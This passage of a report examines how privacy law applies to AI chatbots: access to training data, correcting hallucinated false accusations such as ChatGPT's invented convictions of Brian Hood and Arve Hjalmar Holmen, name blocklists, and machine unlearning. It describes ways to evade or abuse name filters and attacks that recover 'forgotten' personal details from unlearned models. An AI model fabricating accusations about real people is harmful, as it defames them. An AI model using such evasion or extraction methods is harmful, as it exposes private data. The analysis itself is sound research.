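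The federal office nevertheless considered the complaint conditionally resolved. It relied on OpenAI's new masking tool, the company's statement that people rarely ask for access to training data, and the possibility that information OpenAI cannot link to one person "may not constitute the individual's personal information". It concluded that the remaining risk of harm was limited.

Masking is a weak reason to deny access here. It reduces what future models learn, but OpenAI keeps the raw, unmasked text, which still includes the seller's post. If OpenAI searched only the masked version, it could truthfully tell the seller that the number does not appear there while holding hundreds of copies in its archive. The company has promised to keep honouring people's legal rights over old datasets it archives, so a proper search should include them.

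The small number of requests also proves little. OpenAI provided no recent statistics, and the regulators had found that people often did not know their information was in the data. The regulators had jointly recommended a plan to tell people about their right of access to training datasets and let them use it effectively, but OpenAI's specific commitments on access cover only the export tool.

Quebec's regulator also treated the complaints about individual rights as conditionally resolved, but more cautiously. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026), which reproduces the joint findings, the Quebec regulator thought the technical problem might in some circumstances be a "serious practical difficulty" under the province's statute, and left individual disputes to be decided on their facts.

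### Can a failure to find information make it impersonal?

The federal office's third reason is partly circular. OpenAI cannot show John Smith the passages about him because it cannot tell which John Smith they concern. If that means the passages are not his personal information, he has no right to see them, so the difficulty of answering his request removes OpenAI's duty to answer it.

The reasoning conflates whether a passage is about an identifiable person with whether the requester is that person. Suppose a page in the training data reads "John Smith, who runs the bakery on Elm Street in Hamilton, has epilepsy." Anyone in the neighbourhood could identify him, so the sentence is personal information even if OpenAI doesn't know who sent the request. The risk of sending the page to a stranger is a good reason for OpenAI to check the requester's identity, but it doesn't change whether the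 sentence is personal information.

Whether OpenAI can link a passage to someone also depends on what it accepts as evidence. Under the test in *Gordon*, other available information counts, and the requester can supply some of it, such as his old forum username, his employer or the street where he lived. A developer that considers only e-mail addresses and phone numbers will conclude that much more of its data is not about an identifiable person.

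Part of the federal office's argument holds despite this objection. If the only mention is "John Smith was late again", with no date, place or source, it is hard to see how anyone could attribute it to a particular person, and withholding it does little harm. The regulators wrote only that such information "may not" be personal, and they applied the point to some of a small number of requests. According to a footnote in the joint findings, information falls outside Quebec's statute only if it no longer allows anyone to identify the person, directly or indirectly.

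The argument should therefore apply only after a reasonable search with the requester's help. A broader version would affect more than access, because information that is not personal needs no consent, security or retention limit. OpenAI could then avoid those duties for scraped text that the regulators found it had collected unlawfully, simply because it could not sort the text. The broader version would also bring back, through a definition, much the same exception for costly searches that Parliament left out of PIPEDA.

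### Searching trillions of words

Researchers have made very large collections of text searchable at a modest cost, which weakens the claim that looking for one person takes disproportionate effort. Their tools use an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that begin there. All occurrences of "555 0142" are therefore next to each other in the list. To find them, the software checks the middle of the list, discards half, and repeats with the half that remains. Searching a list of 4.6 trillion positions takes about 43 of these steps.

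*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that takes a reply from OLMo 2, the open model that Cooper and colleagues tested for memorization, and searches the model's 3.2 billion training documents for passages that match parts of the reply word for word. The search took about 4.5 seconds per reply on a single machine without specialized AI chips. For most web documents, users can also see the address of the original page. The core software is free, and the method works for any developer that has kept its training data.

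The drawback of this kind of search is that its index is several times larger than the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine, and could then count the occurrences of a short phrase in under half a second. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a thousand terabytes, would take 1,200 machine-days.

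According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), storing an index of the whole internet by earlier methods would have cost about $500,000 a month. The compressed version takes up 7% as much space as the team's previous index, so it would cost roughly $35,000 a month at the same prices. That is a small expense for a company the size of OpenAI, and the same index would serve every later request. Smaller institutions can use these tools too. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* describes an index of 1.36 billion news articles built with the same software.

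A developer could also answer requests without an index by collecting them and searching all its files every two weeks, which would fit within New Zealand's deadline of 20 working days. A hundred machines that each read one gigabyte a second would read a thousand terabytes in under three hours. OpenAI has not published the size of its datasets, so its costs could be higher, and engineers would still have to handle the results.

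These tools appeared after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained. But the hindsight objection is weaker here than it was for masking, because an access request concerns what an organization can find when it receives the request.

OpenAI has a better argument on security. It lists the absence of an index among its privacy safeguards, because without one nobody can easily retrieve everything about a person or build a profile. This is a real benefit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their service could expose personal information in the training text, and an index would give the company another copy of that text to protect. But the company could restrict the index to a few employees and record every search, as banks do with customer accounts. Without any means of search, curious employees can't look up the seller, but the seller can't find out what the company has either.

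Exact search may not find all of a person's information, because it misses misspelled names, different capitalization and phone numbers written out in words. The compressed index saves money but makes it harder to help people with common names, because it is bad at finding two terms in the same document, such as "John Smith" and "Hamilton". The older, larger kind of index does this well. If a common name appeared 200,000 times, fetching a snippet around each mention at two seconds apiece would take one machine more than four days.

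### Why asking the model is not enough

Someone who cannot search the training text might ask the chatbot about themselves. The reply is a sample of what the model can produce, and there is no underlying list to check it against.

If the model produces the bicycle seller's number in one of every 1,000 replies, a developer that asked 100 times would miss it about 90% of the time. If the developer asked many more times, the right number would be hard to pick out from the wrong ones, some of which might belong to other people. The chatbot might also refuse to answer, which would not show whether the weights contain the number.

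Sending the seller a list of such answers would hardly count as access, because the right covers information an organization already holds, and a sentence the model makes up in response to the request did not exist before it. Even if weights can hold personal information, KC and colleagues consider it unclear how a person could fully exercise the right when the model keeps no separate record to look up. A membership test would not settle the matter either, since most positive results for a single web page may be false alarms.

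A developer can test a model better than an outsider can by starting with the training text. It can find the seller's post, give the model the words before the number, and calculate the number's probability, as in the tests for probabilistic memorization. It could then tell the seller that it holds the post and that, given those words, the model produces the number about once in 1,000 attempts. This result would cover only the details the developer found and the prompts it tried, but it would give the seller definite information without the developer having to generate guesses about anyone. None of the three regulators appears to ask for this in its guidance.

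### A rare name and a common one

Suppose the seller is called Ottilie Marrowby, a name nobody else seems to have, and asks a developer for everything it holds about her. She gives her old forum username and her phone number, which she confirms by entering a code the developer sends to the phone. The developer then searches for her name, her username and the number in its usual formats.

The developer's search finds her advertisement, 200 posts with the number in her signature, and a reply that accuses Ottilie Marrowby of dealing in stolen bicycles. A search for the phone number alone would have missed the reply. Because her name is so rare and the reply is in the same thread, the developer can reasonably conclude that the reply is about her. The developer should give her the reply too, since it may matter more to her than her own posts.

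The person who wrote the accusation also has a privacy interest. There is little reason to hide the writer's username if the page is still public, but if the forum has deleted the page, the developer may hold one of the few remaining copies. The developer could black out the username and send the rest, which is roughly what PIPEDA requires when an organization can separate a third party's information.

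Phone companies reassign old numbers, so even in this easy case the code proves only that someone controls the number now, not that they wrote the posts in 2014. A new owner of the number could pass the check and receive Ottilie's posts. Matching the username or name as well reduces this risk, but OpenAI's account of its practice seems to allow a check of the phone number alone.

If John Smith of Hamilton asks the same developer, finding "John Smith" in the training data won't show whether it includes information about him, because such a common name is almost certain to appear. But if he once posted on an epilepsy forum under an unusual username and can still log in to that account, the developer can find those posts and give them to him with some confidence that they are his.

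The developer also finds a page reporting that a John Smith of Hamilton went bankrupt in 2016. If five men in the city have that name and nothing else distinguishes them, there is a 20% chance that the page is about the man who made the request. If the developer sent him ten such passages, roughly eight would be about somebody else. An impostor could also exploit a lenient procedure to collect details about a particular John Smith by claiming to be him.

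Instead of refusing everything, the developer could ask John for facts that would distinguish him, such as his employer in 2016, and compare them with the page before revealing anything from it. Principle 4.9 allows an organization to ask for enough information to answer a request, provided that it uses the answers for nothing else. In Australia, an organization that refuses access must take reasonable steps to find another way of meeting both sides' needs. It might tell John how many unresolved passages name a John Smith in Hamilton, and which websites they came from if that would not reveal something private. It could also send him the addresses of pages that are still online, which would reveal little that he could not find with a search engine.

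## Can false information about a person in a model be corrected?

Developers have no reliable way to correct one false statement about a person inside a trained model. Instead, they stop the chatbot from mentioning the person, block a single detail, or make the chatbot search the web before it answers. Canada's federal privacy regulator found that OpenAI had breached its duties on accuracy and correction, then accepted these substitutes as adequate. They can help someone whose life is well documented online, but for private people they can do little more than stop the chatbot from mentioning them or the false detail.

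### Two convictions that never happened

In 2005, Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. He discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, and ChatGPT was generating false statements that he had gone to prison for the bribery. Hood recalled in The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs and mixed correct names, dates and places with a 30-month jail term.

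Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence, according to a complaint to Norway's data protection regulator by the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025). Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

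Both errors could have arisen without a false statement in the training data. Accurate news reports about the bribery case would have put Hood's name close to words such as "guilty", and a model that predicts likely words could easily connect them wrongly. The story about Holmen looks more like a generic crime report with a few details that the model either learned or guessed correctly. Laws that require companies to correct their records are based on the assumption that a wrong record exists, and in these cases there may be none.

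### Why an invented statement counts

The OAIC and the New Zealand Privacy Commissioner treat made-up details about an identifiable person as personal information, including false statements generated by AI systems (hallucinations). This must be correct, because a right to correct personal information would be useless if false information did not qualify. The New Zealand Commissioner adds that anyone who asks an AI tool a question and receives information about a person has collected it, even if they know it is far-fetched.

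The correction rights in IPP 7 and APP 13 cover only information that an organization holds. OpenAI held the story about Holmen once it was in his saved conversation, and could delete that copy. noyb says the conversation remained after OpenAI released a newer model. It is less clear that a developer holds a false statement that its model has not yet produced but would produce in, say, one reply out of 50. If a model gives the same false answer nearly every time, the argument that it contains the answer is about as strong as it is for a memorized phone number. It is hard to describe a story as held if it comes out differently each time.

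The accuracy duties in APP 10 and PIPEDA's Principle 4.6 avoid this problem because they apply to information that an organization uses or discloses, so they cover a false answer when the chatbot gives it. New Zealand's IPP 8 again applies only to agencies that hold the information.

### How accurate an answer must be

None of the three laws requires perfect accuracy. IPP 8 and APP 10 call for reasonable steps, and the standard in Principle 4.6 depends on how the organization uses the information. In the OAIC's example, an AI system that summarizes insurance claims for assessors needs far more care than one that writes songs.

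Whether information is accurate enough therefore depends largely on how one describes a chatbot's purpose. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the three provincial regulators that it used personal information to develop models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. For that purpose, almost any fluent sentence would be accurate enough. The regulators looked instead at what OpenAI allowed people to do with ChatGPT, which included asking for someone's biography and getting help with hiring decisions. An error that does little harm in a wedding speech could lose someone a home if it appeared in the assessment of a rental application.

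Users could judge whether an answer was good enough only if they knew how often ChatGPT was wrong about people, and OpenAI did not know this. In its own tests, GPT-4 was 70–80% accurate across nine categories such as history and code, and GPT-3.5 averaged 19 percentage points lower, but none of the tests measured statements about individuals. When the regulators asked for such figures, OpenAI cited an outside study that found a 3% error rate when ChatGPT summarized a document the tester had provided. OpenAI then confirmed that it had never measured the accuracy of either model's answers about people.

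OpenAI relied on warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", which ChatGPT displayed in small grey type at the bottom of the page. Hood says the company's reply to his lawyers relied on a similar disclaimer. The regulators found this inadequate, partly because GPT-3.5 gave no sources users could check. When their testers questioned a false claim that an academic had worked on a certain project, ChatGPT repeated it confidently.

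The OAIC accepts disclaimers as one reasonable step, alongside testing before release, output filters and a process for updating a system that produces wrong information. A disclaimer can protect a careful reader, but it does not help Holmen if a neighbour believes the answer without checking it.

Canada's federal regulator and Alberta's found that OpenAI had breached the duty to keep personal information accurate. British Columbia's regulator found a breach only where someone used an answer to make a decision about the person or where the answer went to another organization. Quebec's statute requires accuracy only when an organization uses information to make a decision about someone, and its regulator had no evidence that ChatGPT had done so.

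### Newer models make fewer mistakes

OpenAI later gave the regulators results from PersonQA, a set of questions about people that it uses to provoke false answers. Without web access, its models answered between 15.5% (gpt-oss-20b) and 70% (GPT-4.5) of the questions correctly, with an average of 41%. The remaining 59% may include questions the models declined to answer as well as false answers. The results did not include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5.

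OpenAI reported different tests for GPT-5 (2025). The table gives the share of false claims in answers from the version that reasons before it replies.

| Type of question | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and relationships | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Specific people, places and things | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Biographies of notable people | 1.0% | 3.7% |

OpenAI says this model makes less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, an earlier model. But small error rates add up over a long answer. If a biography contains 30 claims and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 26% with web search and 68% without it. The test also used biographies of notable people, and models have plenty of training text about them, so the error rates could be much higher for someone like Holmen.

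The federal office thought the GPT-5 figures appeared to support OpenAI's claim of improvement and considered the accuracy complaint conditionally resolved. The regulators had recommended that OpenAI measure the accuracy of personal information in ChatGPT's answers, make its warning more conspicuous and link to sources for personal details. OpenAI's additional commitment on accuracy was to link an updated help article, "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?", from a blog post for Canadians.

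### Correction and the attached statement

Under IPP 7, an agency that receives a correction request must take reasonable steps to make the information accurate. APP 13 imposes a similar duty and also requires an organization to act without a request once it is satisfied that information is wrong. Under PIPEDA's Principle 4.9.5, an organization must amend information that a person shows to be wrong, which can mean correcting, deleting or adding information.

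All three laws also cover cases where the person and the organization disagree about a correction. In New Zealand, the person can ask the agency to attach their own statement to the disputed information. In Australia, the organization must associate the person's statement with the information so that it is apparent to users. In Canada, PIPEDA requires the organization to record the unresolved challenge and, where appropriate, tell third parties with access to the information about it.

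These statements matter most when nobody can settle the facts. Ottilie Marrowby, the bicycle seller, may insist she never sold a stolen bicycle, and a developer that scraped the forum reply accusing her can't tell who is right. It could easily add her denial to the reply in its dataset. But if it trained a model on both, the model might still repeat the accusation without the denial.

A note that someone disputes a claim cannot be attached to the claim in a model's weights, and few users would read one in the model's documentation. For a downloadable model, putting such notes in the documentation would also mean publishing a list of accusations. The closest equivalent is probably a filter that detects an answer linking Ottilie to stolen bicycles and adds that she denies it. The filter would have to respond to the accusation, not to her name alone. If a denial appeared whenever someone asked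 about Holmen, people would learn of a murder accusation they would otherwise never have heard. No regulator in the three countries appears to have said whether such a filter would satisfy the law.

### Changing the weights

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it may try to correct a confirmed error by fine-tuning the model. In a 2024 dispute over someone's date of birth, it had said it could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

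A more targeted method, model editing, treats part of a model as a lookup table. In simplified form, the model represents "Brian Hood" as a list of numbers *k* and multiplies it by a table of weights *W*. The result, *Wk*, makes words such as "jail" more or less likely to follow. To get a better result *v*, an editor replaces *W* with

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying the new table by *k* gives exactly *v*. But the model uses the same table for other phrases, so the result for another phrase, *m*, changes by (*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*m* / *k*ᵀ*k*). The last factor measures how much the two phrases overlap, so a phrase with an overlap of 0.8 receives 80% of the change. An edit that makes the model describe Brian Hood, the mayor, as a whistleblower could therefore make it describe a plumber of the same name in much the same way. Practical methods are designed to limit this spillover,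 but small side effects could accumulate over thousands of edits.

An edit can also fail when a question is worded differently. "Who went to prison over the banknote bribery?" produces a different *k*, so it might still lead to Hood's name. Nolte and colleagues could edit GPT-J by replacing "Trump" with "Macron", but Holmen's case has no obvious substitute, because the accurate answer is that the model has no information about him. Fine-tuning may suit his case better, since a developer can train a model to give that answer. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order fine-tuning so that ChatGPT would produce accurate results about Holmen.

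A developer must check that a correction worked, whatever method it used. If the false story appears in none of about 600 test replies, the developer can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than one reply in 200.

### Blocking a name

If OpenAI can't correct an error, it blocks the person's verified information, such as their name. The person sends a request with links to the chat and enough detail to show that the statement is false. OpenAI uses the identity tests that also limit access requests to check that the information relates to the requester, and it checks whether the model produces that information. It then adds the name to a blocklist. One filter checks users' prompts for the name and another checks the answers.

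Hood's complaint may have led to the first such block. Ars Technica found in mid-2023 that ChatGPT failed on his name (*Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, 2024). In December 2024, his was one of at least five names that caused ChatGPT to end a conversation. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal.

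Blocking a person's name suppresses true statements about them as well as false ones. Wilding (2024) notes that the Supreme Court of Victoria commended Hood's courage as a whistleblower. The filter on his name hid this commendation along with the false claim that he had been to prison.

Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. A teacher with a student called Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. For a few days, the chatbot also failed on "David Mayer", a name that probably belongs to hundreds of people. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A prompt engineer showed that someone could deliberately end a user's session by putting a barely legible blocked name in an image, and Ars Technica pointed out that a website could include such a name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

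A filter can be evaded, though less easily than it might seem. TechSpot reported that typing a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it did not work. But a filter that looks only for names won't catch a question and answer that both avoid the name. For example, "The mayor of Hepburn Shire in 2023 went to prison for bribery" would identify Hood to any local reader. The blocks also did not affect OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build apps on the same models.

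People whose identity OpenAI can't verify don't get even this remedy. OpenAI gave the regulators no evidence of how often that happens.

### Blocking one detail

OpenAI now says it can block a specific detail about a public figure while leaving accurate information available. For Hood, this would be much better than blocking his name, because users could still read about the bribery case without the false claim that he went to prison. The filter would have to recognize that claim in any wording, including "served time" and "a former inmate", and still allow sentences saying he never went to jail.

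OpenAI described this option only for public figures, whom it generally identifies by whether they have a Wikipedia page. Holmen may be happy for a chatbot to say nothing about him, but a doctor or plumber whose customers look them up would probably prefer to have only the false claim removed, because they could lose business if they disappeared from the answers.

### Searching the web first

When OpenAI receives a request to correct information about a person, it can now steer its models to search the web whenever a prompt concerns that person. The model then writes its answer from current pages and can link to them, but its weights don't change. According to heise online, noyb credits web search with making the false story about Holmen disappear.

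The method depends on what is online and whether the model interprets it correctly. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a 2023 lawsuit that the technologist Jeffery Battle filed after a Bing search using ChatGPT confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI search summary that called him a sex offender. The Canadian radio station CKOM reported that he learned of it when a First Nation in Nova Scotia confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert.

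Searching can also expose more about a person. When the Canadian regulators put the same questions to GPT-4 with web search and GPT-3.5 without it, GPT-4 disclosed more personal information. And a company can't impose searches or filters on a model that people run themselves. Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, the model with the lowest PersonQA score.

### Why the federal regulator accepted the substitutes

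All four regulators found that OpenAI had failed to let people correct their information. They accepted that it might be almost impossible to guarantee that a model would never repeat a particular error, and that blocking might be the only alternative. They objected to the gaps in OpenAI's approach, especially for people whose identity OpenAI could not verify.

The federal office then considered the complaint conditionally resolved. It reasoned that web search, together with OpenAI's other safeguards, gave people an adequate way to correct information in ChatGPT's outputs. It also expected the company to keep looking for solutions where correction is not feasible.

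This is a sensible reading of a flexible law for someone like Hood, but it is less convincing for private people. The office seems to have taken OpenAI's word that the searches work, although it said elsewhere in the findings that web search did not fully resolve its concerns about accuracy. It also relied on the tool that masks private details before training. That tool can keep the accusation against Ottilie from being linked to her name, but it can't prevent a model from attributing an invented crime to Holmen. The improvements also don't help people who fail the identity check.

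The regulators had found a breach involving both training datasets and outputs, but the federal office's acceptance mentions only outputs. The datasets are easier to correct because they are ordinary text. If a page falsely says that someone went bankrupt, OpenAI could delete or annotate it before training the next model.

### What Hood and Holmen achieved

Hood never brought his case to trial. OpenAI at first ignored his lawyers' letter, then changed the newer version of ChatGPT to describe his role correctly and made the older one return an error. This reduced the damages he could expect, and he told The Courier that he could not afford a trial. Wilding noted that Hood would also have had trouble proving that the false answer reached enough people to justify substantial damages. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) writes that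 a United States defamation claim over another ChatGPT fabrication failed on fairly conventional grounds.

A privacy complaint avoids some of these obstacles, because the accuracy and correction duties do not require proof that many people saw the statement, but it can still be slow. Ireland's regulator took over the lead on Holmen's complaint in 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it, so Holmen has no ruling yet on whether OpenAI must change the model itself.

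## Can a model be made to forget a person?

A developer can reliably remove someone's information from a model only by training a new model without it. This is affordable for a small model that a clinic has fine-tuned on its own records, but a developer can't retrain a large chatbot for every request. Faster methods that alter an existing model have often left the information recoverable or damaged what the model had learned about others. Canada's federal privacy regulator found that OpenAI had failed to let people withdraw consent and have their information deleted. It then accepted output filters and cleaner training data for later models as sufficient.

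### Where the laws call for deletion

None of the three national statutes gives people a general right to erasure, although reformers have proposed one. A duty to delete can still arise from withdrawn consent or from limits on retention. Under PIPEDA, a person can withdraw consent at any time, subject to legal or contractual restrictions and reasonable notice. All three laws limit how long an organization may keep personal information. New Zealand's IPP 9 allows an agency to keep it only as long as the agency's lawful purposes require. Australia's APP 11.2 requires reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify information that an organization no longer needs. Under PIPEDA's Principle 4.5, an organization may keep information only as long as its purposes require, and should then destroy, erase or anonymize it.

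The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts found that OpenAI had no valid consent to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scraped text, so the bicycle seller has no consent to withdraw. But they also reasoned that an organization with neither consent nor another legal basis for keeping information should delete it. On that reasoning, the seller would not need to request deletion.

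In New Zealand, the Act has no general consent requirement, so the seller would have to rely on IPP 9. The right to correction can include deletion, but it is meant for fixing wrong or misleading information, and the seller's number is accurate.

If a model's weights contain the number, the developer's duty to stop keeping it arguably begins when training ends, because the developer has no use for that particular number. The developer can argue that it needs the weights for as long as it offers the model. If it can't remove the number without discarding the model, the words "reasonable steps" in APP 11.2 may excuse the developer. IPP 9 has no such words, so a New Zealand tribunal would have to decide whether the purpose of running a model justifies keeping everything in it.

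### What it means to forget

Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparison with a model that never trained on the data. Let *U* be the model that results from training on everything and then unlearning the seller's post, and *R* the model that results from training without the post. Training involves random choices, so each could turn out in many ways. Unlearning succeeds if, for any set *S* of possible models,

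Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *U* and *R* exchanged, for small values of ε and δ. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, point out that this kind of condition comes from differential privacy and is similarly hard to verify afterwards.

A developer can miss this target by suppressing the number too little or too much. Suppose the original model gave the correct next digit of the seller's number a probability of 42%. A model that never saw the number would give each digit about 10%. If unlearning pushes the correct digit down to 0.001%, anyone who can see the probabilities can identify it as the one digit with an unusually low probability.

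Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish two goals that developers often confuse. Removal eliminates the influence of training data on a model's weights, while suppression keeps certain content out of its outputs. A blocklist, for example, suppresses a name without removing its influence on the weights. Removal does not guarantee what a model will produce, because models generalize. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man could still draw something very like him.

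Removing a person's data may not stop a model from making false claims about them. ChatGPT falsely called Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer, and even if the developer removed every page about him from the training data, the model might still falsely accuse him of a crime.

### Retraining without the data

Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues question that label because retraining removes only information that a developer can observe in the training data. Unwanted information may still be latent in the new model and appear in its outputs. Retraining is also often too expensive for today's largest models. Thousands of people might ask for deletion, and a developer would have to retrain repeatedly even if it combined their requests.

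Some methods give the same guarantee with less retraining. The best known is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. If someone asks the developer to delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contains it. The developer also divides each shard into slices and saves a copy of the model before training on each slice. If the record is in the seventh of ten slices, retraining can start from the copy saved before the seventh.

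SISA works better for a company that keeps one file per customer than for a developer training on a web crawl. If 200 posts contain the seller's number and the developer assigns posts at random to 20 shards, each shard will hold about ten of them, and the developer will have to retrain all 20 models to remove the number. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback because language models improve with more text.

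Data added by fine-tuning is much easier to remove. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on 1,000 records, then repeated the process without 200 of them. The original run took 186 training steps and the repeat took 150. They point out that a developer able to retrain a model can release the retrained version. A clinic that fine-tuned a downloaded model on its helpline transcripts could therefore delete a former patient's transcripts and start again from the same download. This would remove what the model had learned from those transcripts, but not anything the downloaded model had already memorized.

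### Changing an existing model

Gradient ascent, the simplest approximate method, reverses training by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on a passage, which makes the passage less probable. But the loss, −ln *p*, has no upper limit as the passage's probability *p* approaches zero, so the model can end up producing nonsense if the developer doesn't stop in time. Developers therefore usually alternate gradient ascent with ordinary training on text that the model should retain, or penalize changes in the model's answers to other questions.

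Preference-based methods adapt a technique that developers use to teach chatbots which of two answers people prefer. One version trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the person. Another, negative preference optimization, treats the unwanted text as an answer to avoid. In its simplest form, it multiplies the gradient-ascent adjustment by 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the text's current probability divided by its original probability. This factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before, so the adjustments shrink before they ruin the model.

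A third approach disrupts the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces from its input. The developer retrains the model so that text about the seller produces a meaningless list at some layer, while other text produces nearly the same list as before. Later layers then receive little usable information when someone asks about the seller.

Other methods do not change the model's weights. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes one called ULD, in which a developer trains a small second model to remember exactly the material that the main model should forget. At each step of generating text, the software subtracts a multiple of the second model's scores from the main model's scores. This makes the remembered words less likely, but the main model's weights still contain whatever they did before.

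### Benchmarks and their blind spots

Maini and colleagues built TOFU to imitate the case of a private person who appears in a single article. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned models on this material. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else, and the researchers could train a comparison model that had never seen the ones to be forgotten.

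For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU calculates the ratio between the probability of several false answers and that of a reworded true answer. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios are distributed differently from the comparison model's. The benchmark also tests whether the model can still answer questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general knowledge. Maini and colleagues tried four methods and found none effective, because forgetting some authors damaged what the model had learned about the rest.

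Scores have since improved greatly, with ULD reaching 0.99 out of 1 on the task of forgetting two authors. But Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that such methods do not remove the information, because the original model is still there. Anyone with the weights could run it without the subtraction. A method can therefore score almost perfectly on this benchmark, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes as the "de facto testbed", without removing any of the information.

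TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and *Harry Potter* material, both test whether models can forget material they learned in fine-tuning. A model would have learned the seller's post in pre-training, among trillions of other tokens. Wei and colleagues tested a closer case, using biographies they had planted in *Hubble*'s pre-training data. They tried to make the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens forget half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times, while keeping the other half.

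None of the three methods tested reached the target. All of them reduced the model's ability to give information about the people it was supposed to forget, but also about the people it was supposed to remember, and they lowered its performance on unseen test material. The overall pattern was the same when the methods could train on the biographies to be kept. A developer that used such a method for the seller might therefore damage accurate information about other people.

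Material that appeared 256 times is probably hard to make a model forget. Maini and colleagues expect most deletion requests to come from people who appear only a few times, and are optimistic that a model could forget them without much harm. That seems reasonable, but a model is also less likely to have memorized information about those people.

### Recovering "forgotten" postcodes

Hu and colleagues tested unlearning on personal information. They invented 400 people, gave each a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned two models until the models answered every question about these people correctly. They then used five unlearning methods on a few people's details and tried to recover those details from the models' token probabilities.

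After one version of gradient ascent, a model asked for a postcode it had been trained to forget produced nonsense and seemed to have forgotten everything. The researchers then restricted its choices to letters and digits, in the order that Canadian postcodes use, and picked the *least* likely character each time. This recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information, because gradient ascent had made the right characters so improbable that they stood out. The same technique produced nothing useful on a model that had never trained on the postcodes.

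An even simpler attack worked on the preference method that teaches a model to say "I don't know". The researchers only had to rule out refusals and take the most likely valid answer. The table shows the average error, where 0 means every answer was right.

| Detail | Error in ordinary answers | Error when the model had to give a valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
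| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Negative preference optimization resisted these attacks better, but it had made the model forget less to begin with. For postcodes, searching more of the model's most likely answers still came closer to the truth than random guessing, so some trace of the postcodes remained. Settings that made a model harder to attack also tended to make it worse at other tasks.

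The models in the experiment had to forget only five people's postcodes, and they had memorized every detail perfectly, whereas a large model is unlikely to memorize a single forum post that well. An ordinary ChatGPT user couldn't carry out the attack, because it needs probabilities that the service doesn't show. But the developer can see them, and so can anyone who downloads a model's weights. A regulator should therefore not accept a chatbot's refusal to give a number as proof that the developer deleted it.

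Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.537 to 0.531 and the software rounds both to 0.5, the change disappears. Earlier research found that compression brought back some forgotten general knowledge, but Hu and colleagues found that it recovered little of the personal information on its own and more when combined with their other attacks.

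Further training may also undo unlearning. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers fine-tuned models to extract personal information memorized in pre-training, which suggests that information can remain in the weights after a model stops producing it. A company that downloads an unlearned model and fine-tunes it for its own customers might accidentally make it produce the seller's number again.

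### Telling forgetting from damage

Developers commonly check unlearning with a membership test, which tries to distinguish the deleted records from records the model never saw. If the test can't tell them apart, its AUC will be about 0.5, and the developers conclude that the model has forgotten the deleted records. Gulati and Wunder tried this test on models they had retrained without the deleted records, so they already knew that those models had not learned from them.

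On a set of scientific abstracts, the retrained models scored about 0.47, as they should. On a set of books, they scored 0.122 and 0.257, which would normally mean that the test could easily distinguish the deleted books from the comparison books. The scores were probably this low because the comparison books came from a different collection. When the researchers replaced them with unused books from the same collection, one model's score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. A developer that chose its comparison records badly could therefore fail a model that had forgotten all the deleted records, or pass one that had not.

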